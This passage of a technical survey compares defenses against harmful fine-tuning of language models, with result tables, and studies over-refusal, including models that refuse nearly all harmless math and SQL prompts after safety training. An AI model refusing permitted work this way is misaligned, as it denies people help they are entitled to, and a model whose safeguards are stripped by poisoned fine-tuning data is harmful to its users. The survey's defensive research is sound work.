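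Two of their other results fit this explanation. Penalizing movement along the alignment direction instead did not improve safety, as expected if updates hardly move in that direction. They also tested a version for providers without a base model, which uses harmful data to identify harmful directions and steers training away from them. With 10% harmful data, the average harmful score on AG News was 9.0% with this more targeted version, 3.2% with the main version and 14.8% without a defense.

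The table compares AsFT with SafeLoRA on Llama 2 7B Chat, trained on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. Each cell gives task performance, with the harmful score in brackets.

| Task | Undefended | SafeLoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.50% (48.0%) | 89.24% (11.2%) | 93.32% (6.0%) |
| AG News | 84.30% (17.6%) | 81.20% (5.6%) | 84.30% (4.0%) |
| GSM8K | 23.80% (56.0%) | 23.60% (36.0%) | 26.00% (14.4%) |
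| AlpacaEval (open-ended instructions) | 49.80% (20.4%) | 54.70% (5.2%) | 58.90% (3.2%) |

AsFT did better than SafeLoRA on every task and lost at most 1.2 points compared with undefended training. On other models, AG News accuracy rose 2.0 points with Llama 3 but fell 2.4 with Qwen 2 and 1.7 with Gemma 2. Accuracy stayed stable as Yang and colleagues raised $\lambda$ to 10 but fell at higher values.

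AsFT's math result is weak evidence that the model learned math. Qi and colleagues, in their paper on the first few tokens of an answer, measured 25.5% on GSM8K for the same model before any fine-tuning. Evaluation methods differ between papers, but the model may have learned no math from undefended training, which scored 23.8%, and AsFT's 26.0% may be close to the starting score. A penalty that only kept the model from changing could have produced the same result.

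### SaLoRA: protecting activations

SaLoRA limits what the adapter can add to a layer's output. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, run about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through the model and record the inputs $X_h$ to each adapted layer. They find the 32 directions in which the layer's outputs $WX_h$ are largest and store them as the columns of a matrix $U$. A fixed matrix then removes those directions from everything the adapter produces:

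$$\text{output} = W'x + C B A x, \qquad C = I - UU^\top.$$

If $U$ contained only the first coordinate of the output, training could change every coordinate except the first. $W'$ is the original weight matrix minus the adapter's initial contribution, so the model starts training with its original behavior.

Li and colleagues also replace LoRA's usual starting values for $A$ and $B$ with values computed partly from the customer's data. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on a commonsense dataset and averaged accuracy over eight tests. At rank 16, accuracy was 62.9% with SaLoRA and 59.2% with LoRA. At rank 32, it was 62.3% with SaLoRA and 60.5% with LoRA, and at rank 64 SaLoRA was about three points ahead. The harmful score was at most 1.4% with SaLoRA, compared with 5.8% to 8.5% with LoRA.

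Much of the advantage comes from HellaSwag, where LoRA scored between 30% and 33%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and SaLoRA scored between 48% and 53%. Without that test, SaLoRA no longer leads at rank 32 (64.4% versus LoRA's 64.7%). SaLoRA's better starting values also explain part of the gain. PiSSA, a LoRA variant with improved starting values but no safety module, averaged 61.2%, 61.9% and 65.9% at the three ranks. SaLoRA was ahead of it by 1.7 and 0.4 points at the first two ranks and behind by 0.2 at the third.

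With LoRA's usual starting values, SaLoRA did worse than plain LoRA. The restriction itself therefore reduces accuracy, even though it removes only 32 of the 4,096 output directions in each adapted layer. Li and colleagues suggest that it interferes with convergence. The choice of directions may also contribute. They pick the directions where harmful prompts produce the largest outputs, without checking whether harmless prompts produce large outputs there too, so some of the 32 may matter for language in general.

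### SafeLoRA on tasks with checkable answers

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, tested SafeLoRA the way customers usually fine-tune, by trying several settings and keeping the most accurate model. Most papers on defenses fix the settings in advance. They trained four models on four harmless tasks with checkable answers: GSM8K, multiple-choice science questions with written reasoning (Science10k), school science questions answered with one letter (ARC), and true-or-false questions about a passage (BoolQ).

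For each model and task, the researchers tried two LoRA ranks and two choices of layers, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They then applied SafeLoRA to each of the 20 resulting LoRA checkpoints to produce a defended version. They selected the most accurate LoRA checkpoint, along with the most accurate and the safest SafeLoRA checkpoints. They used Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify harmful content, to evaluate the answers to 1,840 unsafe prompts.

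The table below gives accuracy in percent, with the harmful score in brackets. The last column gives the retained gain for the safest and the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoints.

| Task and model | Starting model | LoRA | SafeLoRA, safest | SafeLoRA, most accurate | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 1B | 9.70 (9.4) | 35.78 (11.2) | 31.08 (5.7) | 32.68 (7.2) | 82%, 88% |
| GSM8K, Llama 8B | 45.94 (5.1) | 68.46 (6.9) | 49.73 (2.5) | 67.78 (3.2) | 17%, 97% |
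| GSM8K, Qwen 4B | 57.70 (27.0) | 72.78 (8.5) | 78.09 (6.6) | 79.08 (6.9) | 135%, 142% |
| GSM8K, Qwen 8B | 44.43 (6.8) | 76.80 (7.0) | 70.96 (5.1) | 81.58 (5.9) | 82%, 115% |
| Science10k, Llama 1B | 26.13 (9.4) | 55.40 (10.8) | 46.33 (6.0) | 47.40 (8.3) | 69%, 73% |
| Science10k, Llama 8B | 48.07 (5.1) | 74.07 (3.6) | 67.73 (3.3) | 69.93 (6.7) | 76%, 84% |
| Science10k, Qwen 4B | 29.47 (27.0) | 75.27 (14.2) | 76.80 (8.3) | 76.80 (8.3) | 103%, 103% |
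| Science10k, Qwen 8B | 23.73 (6.8) | 77.73 (5.7) | 67.80 (6.6) | 75.93 (9.7) | 82%, 97% |
| ARC, Llama 1B | 19.28 (9.4) | 68.64 (10.7) | 63.50 (3.1) | 67.61 (4.8) | 90%, 98% |
| ARC, Llama 8B | 76.35 (5.1) | 85.60 (6.5) | 82.78 (1.8) | 85.60 (5.2) | 70%, 100% |
| ARC, Qwen 4B | 78.15 (27.0) | 86.89 (48.7) | 84.83 (4.5) | 85.86 (5.8) | 76%, 88% |
| ARC, Qwen 8B | 86.38 (6.8) | 91.00 (35.8) | 91.52 (18.3) | 91.77 (18.6) | 111%, 117% |
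| BoolQ, Llama 1B | 42.12 (9.4) | 87.31 (17.1) | 85.25 (12.8) | 86.56 (17.1) | 95%, 98% |
| BoolQ, Llama 8B | 72.00 (5.1) | 90.81 (7.8) | 90.44 (7.1) | 90.69 (10.0) | 98%, 99% |
| BoolQ, Qwen 4B | 87.19 (27.0) | 90.06 (5.2) | 88.00 (4.5) | 89.94 (5.2) | 28%, 96% |
| BoolQ, Qwen 8B | 87.25 (6.8) | 91.31 (7.1) | 90.31 (6.5) | 90.94 (8.2) | 75%, 91% |

The choice of checkpoint can matter more than the defense. On GSM8K with Llama 8B, the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint scored 67.78%, less than a point below LoRA. The safest scored 49.73%, losing most of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning. Choosing it lowered the harmful score from 3.18% to 2.50%, a difference of about 13 answers out of 1,840. A provider that always shipped the safest checkpoint would give this customer a model 18 points less accurate, for a safety improvement that could be due to chance.

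Comparing the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint with LoRA also exaggerates SafeLoRA's effect, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose the LoRA checkpoint for accuracy alone, and some other LoRA checkpoints were probably safer. It is fairer to compare the checkpoints chosen for accuracy under each method. On the Llama models, SafeLoRA was then never more accurate than LoRA, and its largest loss was eight points, on Science10k with the 1B model. On the Qwen models, it was more accurate in four of eight comparisons, including both on GSM8K, where Qwen 8B rose from 76.80% to 81.58%. Perhaps LoRA had overfitted, and shrinking part of the update helped.

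SafeLoRA didn't reliably make these accurate models safer. On Science10k with Qwen 8B, it lowered accuracy by 1.8 points and raised the harmful score from 5.7% to 9.7%. The harmful score also rose on Science10k with Llama 8B and on BoolQ with both 8B models.

Some starting scores suggest that the models had trouble with the answer format. Llama 1B scored 19% on ARC, where most questions have four options and guessing would give about 25%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues acknowledge that small format differences may have lowered their accuracy figures. Part of the gain that SafeLoRA retained therefore probably came from learning to answer in the expected format.

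### One-word answers to dangerous questions

The highest harmful scores in the table come from the Qwen models after training on ARC. They had learned to answer every question with one letter and often did the same with safety prompts. A Llama 8B model trained on BoolQ answered "FALSE" when asked how to destroy evidence of a murder. Such replies don't help anyone commit a crime, but Llama Guard classified many of them as unsafe, probably because its training data contained few similar exchanges.

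Qwen 4B's harmful score of 48.7% after ARC training therefore greatly overstates the danger. SafeLoRA lowered the score to 4.5%, but this drop is also hard to interpret because the defense partly restored the model's ability to write normal sentences. Some of the drop may have occurred because the judge could classify the better-formed answers correctly.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity alongside harmful scores. Perplexity can flag incoherent answers because it is high when another language model, here GPT-2, gives a text low probability. They also suggest rewriting the safety prompts in the format of the customer's task. This would test a multiple-choice model on harmful multiple-choice questions, which is closer to how people would use it.

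The choice of safety prompts can determine whether a model appears more or less safe after fine-tuning, even when its answers are coherent. After GSM8K training, Llama 8B was safer than the starting model on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, but less safe on 500 clearly malicious prompts from BeaverTails.

### Do safety and usefulness share directions?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* that the directions that most affect safety also most affect the model's other behavior, so no fixed set of directions contains safety alone. This contradicts the assumption behind SafeLoRA and SaLoRA. If this is correct, a defense that blocks updates along those directions must also block useful learning.

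They trained five small models separately on math problems and on harmful answers. They then kept only the part of each update that lay in the strongest directions of the difference between aligned and base weights. As a comparison, they kept only the part in randomly chosen directions. The table shows the share of the full update's effect that remained when they kept half the directions. Math is the gain in GSM8K accuracy, and harm is the increase in a harmfulness rating on a 1-to-5 scale.

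| Model | Math gain, alignment half | Math gain, random half | Harm, alignment half | Harm, random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 14% | 44% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52% | 39% | 56% | 43% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 25% |

The math shares are rough, especially for Qwen2.5 7B, because the published accuracies have only two decimals. But the alignment directions carried more of both effects on all five models. This is a serious problem for the reasoning behind SafeLoRA, which treats the part of an update inside those directions as safe. A harmful update confined to them still did about half its damage or more. SafeLoRA can protect a model anyway, perhaps because it works mainly by shrinking updates, as its formula suggests.

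Ponkshe and colleagues also trained on math data with 20% harmful examples and removed the alignment directions from the update. Math accuracy and harmfulness fell together. In another test, they compared the main directions of the updates from useful training, harmful training and alignment. The overlap was largest between useful and harmful training in the aligned models, and it was never largest between harmful training and alignment.

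The SafeLoRA results only partly support the objection. The losses on Science10k with both Llamas fit it, but on GSM8K, Qwen 4B was more accurate and less harmful with SafeLoRA than with LoRA. On Llama 8B, SafeLoRA more than halved the harmful score after GSM8K training and kept 97% of the accuracy gain. This can happen even if task gains and harm share directions, because harm need not grow in proportion to the size of an update. In the table above, keeping a random half of the update preserved 50% of Llama 2's math gain but only 25% of the harm. On some models, making an update smaller can therefore reduce harm proportionally more than it reduces the task gain, without targeting any special safety directions.

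The objection applies less to SafeGrad, which doesn't rely on a fixed subspace. Two updates can use the same directions without opposing each other. For example, $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ lie in the same plane but are perpendicular. Removing the whole plane would destroy both, while removing only the direction of one leaves the other intact. SafeGrad removes a single direction at a time and recomputes it at every step, which may be why it lost so little accuracy. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such local directions can strongly affect refusals in a given model. They tested only fixed linear subspaces, with math as the only useful task, and didn't run any of the four defenses. SafeGrad's tests were mostly easy classification tasks, so they don't show what happens when a customer's task strongly opposes the safety gradient, as $(1, -3)$ does in the example.

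## Refusing harmless requests after a defense

Task accuracy rarely reveals over-refusal, so researchers measure it with special sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

### XSTest and OR-Bench

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts of ten types that a model should answer, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. One safe prompt is "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" The unsafe prompts matter because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones.

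*OR-Bench* (2024) is much larger, with 80,000 machine-generated prompts in ten categories that models often refuse. Many researchers use only its hard subset, about 1,300 prompts that even strong models tend to refuse. *OR-Bench* defines over-refusal as any refusal where a safe and plausible answer was possible. This includes borderline cases, such as a shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

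Newer models have fairly low refusal rates on both XSTest and OR-Bench. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, ran the same models on several prompt collections and found average refusal rates of 12.1% on XSTest and 6.2% on OR-Bench. The rate was 40.5% on their own collection of harmless prompts, partly because they kept only prompts that at least one model had refused. A low refusal rate on XSTest is therefore weak evidence that a recent model handles sensitive questions well.

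Neither test measures whether a model refuses inputs from the customer's own task. A refused math problem counts as a wrong answer, so it lowers task accuracy and looks like a failure to learn. Refusals may explain part of the large drop in GPT-3.5's accuracy that Eiras and colleagues found with plain safety data. A provider could check for this by counting refusals separately on held-out task examples.

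### How harmless wording becomes a cue for refusal

Harmful training prompts contain a lot of harmless wording. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request for help making a fake testimonial video. Training the model to refuse this request links refusal to both the deception and the harmless phrases "can you help me" and "create a video". Xue and colleagues call these harmless cues refusal triggers.

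In a simple model of over-refusal, a prompt's refusal score is $w_1 a + w_2 b$, where $a = 1$ if the prompt contains the word "kill" and $b = 1$ if it is a request for help hurting someone. Both weights start at 0. Training the model to refuse a prompt with both features raises both weights, say to 1. That prompt then scores 2, but a question about how to kill a Python process also scores 1, up from 0, even though that question was not in the training data.

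Training on an answer to a geography question changes nothing, because that question has neither feature. Training on an answer to the Python question lowers $w_1$ back to 0. The Python question then scores 0 and the harmful prompt scores 1, so the model no longer over-refuses, but it also refuses the harmful prompt less firmly.

Lu and colleagues, in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, describe the same effect for real models. When a training step teaches the model to refuse prompt $x$, the probability of refusing another prompt $x'$ changes roughly in proportion to a similarity $K$:

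$$\Delta P(\text{refuse} \mid x') \propto K(x', x), \qquad K(x', x) = \nabla_\theta z(x')\, \nabla_\theta z(x)^\top,$$

where $z$ is the model's raw output scores for the next token. $K$ is large if changing the same weights affects both prompts. In the simple model, it is 2 between the harmful prompt and itself, and 1 between the harmful prompt and the Python question. Lu and colleagues estimated $K$ for small samples of prompts and found that it stayed high between harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes throughout safety training. Ordinary training on refusals therefore doesn't teach the model to separate them.

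### Testing the triggers

Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each harmful training prompt and keep the rest. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to access the cabinet legally and securely. They also had GPT-4o write three versions of each resulting trigger, each less similar to the original than the last. The least similar version of the cabinet prompt asks only how to obtain documents safely from an office.

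The model was a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusal behavior had already been removed. It was trained with the loss $\alpha L_{\text{refuse}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{harmless}}$, so $\alpha = 1$ means training on refusals alone. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that the model refused.

| Harmless prompts | Before training | Refusals only ($\alpha = 1$) | With harmless data ($\alpha = 0.2$) |
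|---|---|---|---|
| Original triggers | 3.63% | 100.00% | 71.37% |
| Reworded, same content | 3.23% | 100.00% | 70.56% |
| One detail dropped | 3.21% | 99.60% | 64.26% |
| Several details dropped | 2.01% | 96.39% | 45.38% |

The model trained only on refusals refused nearly everything, so the last column is the most informative. When the training data also included harmless examples, the model refused less often as the prompts became less like the harmful originals. Llama 2, trained with a variant in which refusals follow a few words of agreement, showed a similar decline in refusals, from 66.94% to 31.73%.

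Xue and colleagues also found that harmless prompts a model refused had hidden states closer to those of the triggers than harmless prompts it answered did. This fits their explanation, but the triggers still resemble the harmful prompts they came from. The model may have refused these prompts because they resembled harmful ones overall, not because of any particular harmless phrase.

### Refusing math problems and database queries

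Xue and colleagues also measured refusals on two kinds of input that customers use, math problems from GSM8K and requests for SQL queries. They compared two sources of harmless training data, about 22,000 examples from Alpaca and 248 examples built from the triggers. They tested each source with supervised training and with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for safe answers.

All rows in the table refer to the same Llama 3 model. Koala is a collection of ordinary chat requests. The last column gives the share of harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench that the model didn't refuse.

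| Training | Koala refused | GSM8K refused | SQL refused | OR-Bench hard refused | Harmful prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00% | 0.00% | 0.8% | 16.83% | 85.71% |
| Supervised, Alpaca | 57.22% | 95.75% | 99.1% | 99.85% | 1.36% |
| Supervised, triggers | 21.11% | 0.99% | 5.4% | 59.21% | 7.95% |
| Reinforcement, Alpaca | 6.67% | 0.00% | 2.1% | 98.48% | 8.22% |
| Reinforcement, triggers | 4.44% | 0.00% | 1.3% | 57.09% | 25.33% |

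Both models trained with Alpaca refused more than 98% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, but only one of them refused any math problems, and it refused nearly all of them. An OR-Bench score is therefore a poor predictor of whether a model will answer a customer's own inputs.

The 95.75% refusal rate on math is extreme, and an ordinary safety mixture would probably cause much less over-refusal. When Lu and colleagues repeated Bianchi and colleagues' recipe, their three models refused between 21% and 34% of the safe XSTest prompts. Xue and colleagues' loss may have given refusals far more weight than their share of the examples. They also didn't train the models on math or SQL, whereas a customer's data would include many answered examples of the customer's task.

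According to Xue and colleagues, training on triggers helped most with math and SQL because words such as "drop" and "execute" sound dangerous but have harmless technical meanings. This could explain the SQL result, but grade-school math problems contain few such words. The model trained with Alpaca had probably learned to refuse almost any prompt that didn't look like an Alpaca instruction.

The trigger examples reduced over-refusal with far less data than Alpaca, but they didn't remove it. In Xue and colleagues' supervised results for two models and five sets of harmless prompts, refusals were higher than before training in nine of ten cases and unchanged in the other, although they write that refusals fell below their starting level. The trigger examples also left the model less safe than Alpaca did. Less similar versions of the triggers lowered the share of unrefused harmful prompts to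 about 4%, but raised refusals on Koala to 55–60%.

### After training on a customer's task

In *DataRx*, Zhang and colleagues measured over-refusal in a setting much closer to a customer's. They fine-tuned their three models on GSM8K mixed with different shares of safety data, then used a classifier to count refusals on XSTest. Mixtures that made a model safer generally also made it refuse more harmless prompts.

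A small amount of Aegis data lowered attack success considerably, and adding more sometimes raised it again, so a provider has little reason to use much more. Random BeaverTails examples made the models less safe, and more so as their share grew. A low over-refusal rate after training on them could just mean that the model refuses fewer requests of every kind, including harmful ones.

Undefended fine-tuning can reduce over-refusal in the same way, by weakening all refusals. If the defended model refuses more harmless prompts than the undefended one, the defense may only have preserved over-refusal that was already in the starting model. The provider also has to compare the defended model with the starting model to find out whether the defense added any over-refusal.

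The results described earlier for Lisa, SafeLoRA and AsFT cover harmful answers and task performance, but not over-refusal. The way these defenses work suggests that a penalty keeping the model's outputs near the starting model's should mostly preserve existing over-refusals without adding new ones. Shrinking the update after training should do much the same. Alternating task training with blocks of refusals seems riskier, because every safety block can strengthen the link between harmless wording and refusal. A provider would need to test these predictions.

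### Different training methods on one curve

Bianchi and colleagues found in 2023 that too many safety examples make a model refuse safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones. They called this exaggerated safety. One obvious possible cause was the refusals in the training data, which might train the model to refuse requests in general.

Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, tested this by removing the refusals altogether. They paired harmful prompts with harmful answers and trained the model away from those answers. One of their two losses lowers the probability $Q_\theta(y \mid x)$ of a harmful answer $y$ to prompt $x$:

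$$L = -\log\left(1 - Q_\theta(y \mid x)\right).$$

The other loss pushes the model's predicted tokens away from the harmful ones in meaning, as measured by the model's token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens), so it also discourages synonyms of the harmful words. Both losses were combined with ordinary training on Alpaca.

The researchers trained four base models with these losses and with Bianchi and colleagues' method, which used safe answers to the same harmful prompts. They plotted over-refusal on XSTest against safety at different points in training. The models were unsafe and refused few harmless prompts early on, but became safer and refused more of them as training continued. The points from all three methods fell along the same curve. Training on refusals can't be the only cause of over-refusal, since models trained without them had the same problem.

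Training with the loss based on meaning needed less data. With only 100 harmful prompts in training, Llama 7B gave 70 harmful answers on a test of hateful requests when trained on safe answers, and five when trained with the loss based on meaning. But the model trained with this loss still refused more harmless prompts as it became safer.

All three methods used the same harmful prompts, so they could all have linked the same harmless wording to danger. In the simple model above, any method that makes the model less likely to answer the prompt with both features can also raise the weight on "kill". The shared curve suggests that changing the loss alone doesn't help much. Adding harmless prompts that contain the same words, or changing how the model represents harmful and harmless prompts, might still help.

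### Adding harmless lookalikes

Lu, Sinha and Varakantham tried to reduce over-refusal without making the model less safe. They added 3,335 harmless prompts to the training data, each built around words from their harmful prompts and answered by another language model. This made Llama 7B less safe. When they strengthened the penalty on harmful answers to compensate, the model began to give some answers in languages other than English.

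Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, had more success with models that reason at length before answering. To their safety data of 1,000 harmful requests with reasoned safe answers, they added 915 harmless requests structured like the harmful ones. Averaged over two models, the share of harmless XSTest prompts answered rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, while the safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. Average reasoning accuracy rose from 56.3% to 57.2%.

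The share of unsafe answers rose from 6.0% to 9.7%, and a shorter round of safety training might have produced the same trade-off between safety and over-refusal. To show a real improvement, Wang, Tu and colleagues would have needed to compare refusals of harmless requests between models with equal safety rates.

*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) trains Llama 3 70B to break off and refuse even in the middle of a harmful answer. Compared with ordinary safety training, this lowered average attack success from 70.6% to 8.8% but raised over-refusal on XSTest from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding 200 XSTest prompts to the training data brought over-refusal down to 18.0%, about the same as after ordinary safety training, with attack success still much lower at 13.2%.

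The improvement in over-refusal is uncertain because the training and test prompts came from the same collection. If all 200 added prompts were safe, only 50 safe prompts remained for testing, and 18.0% would mean nine refusals. The attacks also used tricks such as hiding the harmful request in a programming task. Training a model to refuse partway through an answer especially helps against such tricks, so the advantage might be smaller for plainly worded requests.

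### Partial answers in FalseReject

*FalseReject* trains models to answer sensitive questions by distinguishing the safe and unsafe readings of a prompt, helping with the safe one and warning about the other. Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained several base models on 1,300 of its examples mixed with 12,000 from Tulu 3, a general training collection. The table compares this mixture with Tulu 3 alone. The first two result columns give the share of answers counted as acceptable.

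| Model and data | Harmless prompts, OR-Bench hard | Harmful prompts, Sorry-Bench | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, Tulu 3 | 53.30% | 91.78% | 68.61% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with FalseReject | 77.48% | 94.67% | 72.63% |
| Llama 3 8B, Tulu 3 | 44.58% | 94.67% | 51.33% |
| Llama 3 8B, with FalseReject | 64.67% | 95.56% | 51.48% |

Both models improved on harmless and harmful prompts at once, which would put them off the trade-off curve, but the scoring favors the style that the training data teaches. Safe partial compliance is acceptable for either kind of prompt, as are full compliance for harmless prompts and refusal for harmful ones. A model that gave a cautious partial answer to everything would therefore score 100% on both.

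Zhang, Xu and colleagues also added a long-reasoning version of FalseReject to OpenThoughts, a training set for reasoning models. When trained on OpenThoughts alone, Llama 3 8B gave acceptable answers to 98.33% of the hard OR-Bench prompts but only 17.12% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench. With FalseReject added, both figures were 100%. The data made the model safer, but the scores don't measure how often a harmless user got a complete answer. A customer who needs a short, direct reply might also be unhappy with an explanation of safe and unsafe contexts.

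### Separating the prompts before safety training

Lu and colleagues try to lower the similarity $K$. Before safety training, their method, DCR, trains the model to separate the hidden states of 250 safe XSTest prompts from those of 500 harmful prompts in a middle layer, while keeping the later layers frozen. The model then gets the same safety training as Bianchi and colleagues' models. If the separation works, learning to refuse a harmful prompt should have less effect on harmless prompts that resemble it.

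The table compares DCR with the original recipe and with a version whose training data also includes the XSTest prompts paired with helpful answers. The last column shows average accuracy on five question-answering tests.

| Model | Method | OR-Bench hard refused | Harmful prompts answered safely | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Original recipe | 28% | 72% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | XSTest prompts added | 31% | 77% | 60.2% |
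| Qwen2.5 1.5B | DCR | 17% | 81% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original recipe | 66% | 95% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | XSTest prompts added | 47% | 95% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | DCR | 29% | 94% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Original recipe | 41% | 93% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | XSTest prompts added | 41% | 91% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | DCR | 15% | 91% | 61.2% |

This is the best evidence that a method can improve on the curve. DCR more than halved Qwen2.5 7B's refusals of harmless prompts and lowered its safety by one point, while the smaller Qwen model improved on both measures. OR-Bench is a fair test because DCR's training didn't use OR-Bench prompts. Adding the same XSTest prompts to the ordinary training data improved Qwen2.5 7B's OR-Bench results but not Llama 3's.

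DCR reduced general ability, especially for Llama 3, whose accuracy on OpenBookQA fell from 45% to 39%. An automatic judge also slightly preferred the original recipe's answers for the two larger models. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that separating the prompts may damage some of the model's knowledge, because the method doesn't explicitly protect it.

These remedies come from general safety training, mostly of base models that had not yet learned to refuse. They apply to customer fine-tuning only by analogy, because a customer starts with a model that already refuses and needs fewer safety examples. The customer's own data may also act as harmless lookalikes. For example, a poison-control center's training set would contain many answered questions about dangerous doses. If the trigger explanation is right, training on these answers should reduce refusals of similar questions, but it could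 also weaken refusals of harmful questions about the same drugs.

A provider could build lookalikes for other customers from its own safety prompts, as Xue and colleagues did, and add them to each fine-tuning job. DCR would fit better in the original alignment, where the provider could apply it once and check the damage to general knowledge before customers start training.

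## Harmfulness against accuracy when defenses share one test

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their own defense with their own choice of models, data and harmful prompts. A fair comparison of two defenses requires running both in the same set-up and measuring both harmfulness and task accuracy, because a defense can improve one by making the other worse.

### Dominance and the frontier

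One result dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. A model with a harmful score of 20% and an accuracy of 70% dominates one with 30% and 65%. It doesn't dominate one with 10% and 50%, which is safer but less accurate. Choosing between those two depends on how much accuracy the provider would give up for safety.

The frontier is the set of results that no other result dominates. The comparison should also include the starting model and the undefended model, since a provider could ship either.

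### Entesari and Fazlyab's comparison

Entesari and Fazlyab compared seven existing defenses with their own on SST-2, AG News and GSM8K, using Qwen 3.5 4B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Lisa, SafeGrad, AsFT, SaLoRA and SafeLoRA act during or just after the customer's training, while Vaccine and Booster change the provider's earlier alignment.

Each run made 20 passes through 1,000 examples. The harmful examples counted toward the 1,000, so a higher poison ratio left fewer task examples. Entesari and Fazlyab repeated each run with three random seeds and measured accuracy on 200 test items per task. They used a classifier to judge the models' answers to 700 harmful prompts.

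Their own method limits how much worse the model may get on safety data. Let $\Delta_i$ be the rise in the loss on safety example $i$ since the customer's training began. An average can hide a few bad cases: if ten losses in 100 rise by 1 and the rest don't change, the average rise is only 0.1. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore start from a chance constraint, which limits the share of examples that get worse by more than a threshold $\tau$:

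$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\Delta_i > \tau\} \le \alpha.$$

They set $\tau = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, so at most 5% of the examples may get worse by more than 0.1. A count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a ramp that is never smaller than the count:

$$g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\left(1+\beta(\Delta_i-\tau),\,0\right) - \alpha \le 0.$$

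With the paper's setting of $\beta = 10$, the expression inside the maximum simplifies to $10\Delta_i$, so the condition requires the average of $\max(\Delta_i, 0)$ to be at most 0.005. This is much stricter than the chance constraint. If 4% of the losses rose by 0.2 and the rest stayed the same, the chance constraint would still hold, but the average rise would be 0.008. At these settings, the method therefore limits the average rise in loss, without letting decreases on some examples offset increases on others.

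At each step with learning rate $\eta$, the weights change by

$$-\eta\left(\nabla L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \nabla g\right), \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{g/\eta - \nabla g\cdot\nabla L_{\text{task}}}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\right).$$

If an ordinary step would keep $g$ at or below zero, $\lambda$ is zero and the step is unchanged. Otherwise, $\lambda$ is just large enough to bring $g$ to zero, as estimated from the slope of $g$. In the earlier example, the task gradient is $(3,-1)$. With $\nabla g = (0,1)$ and $\eta = 0.1$, an ordinary step would raise $g$ by 0.1. If $g$ is $-0.2$, the step is unchanged. If $g$ is 0, the gradient becomes $(3, 0)$, the same as after SafeGrad's surgery. If $g$ is already 0.05, the gradient becomes $(3, 0.5)$, which pushes the model back toward safety. SafeGrad removes the conflicting part of every conflicting gradient, whereas this method intervenes only when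 a step would exceed a small allowance.

### A frontier for math

The table shows results for Qwen 3.5 4B on GSM8K at a 5% poison ratio, which was the mildest attack in the study and the closest to what a careless but honest customer might upload.

| Model | Harmful score | Accuracy | Retained gain | Which results dominate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 35.0% | 17.0% | – | none |
| Chance-constrained | 38.6% | 39.5% | 45% | none |
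| SafeGrad | 41.5% | 62.3% | 92% | none |
| SaLoRA | 46.9% | 68.3% | 104% | none |
| Undefended | 47.0% | 66.5% | 100% | SaLoRA |
| Lisa | 42.0% | 37.7% | 42% | SafeGrad, chance-constrained |
| AsFT | 36.7% | 15.3% | −3% | starting model |
| SafeLoRA | 35.4% | 14.7% | −5% | starting model |

With either AsFT or SafeLoRA, the provider would have paid for a full training run and ended up with a model no safer and no better at math than the starting model. The accuracy drops of about two points are within the noise, so the training may not have harmed the model's math, but nothing suggests that it helped.

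SaLoRA is on the frontier and didn't hurt learning here, but it failed to protect the model. Its harmful score is only 0.1 points below the undefended model's, a difference of less than one prompt in 700.

That leaves SafeGrad and the chance-constrained method as the serious options. SafeGrad prevented 46% of the rise in the harmful score and kept nearly all of the accuracy gain, while the chance-constrained method prevented 70% of the rise but kept less than half of the gain. Compared with the chance-constrained model, the SafeGrad model gives about 20 more harmful answers in 700 and correctly answers 23 more of every 100 math problems. SafeGrad seems the better choice for most customers at this poison ratio.

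Being on the frontier is also a fairly weak recommendation, because a model can be on it and still do no better than a mix of two others. If a provider sent a random 55% of requests to the SafeGrad model and the rest to the starting model, the mix would on average match the chance-constrained model's harmful score and get about 42% of the math problems right, slightly more than the chance-constrained model's 39.5%.

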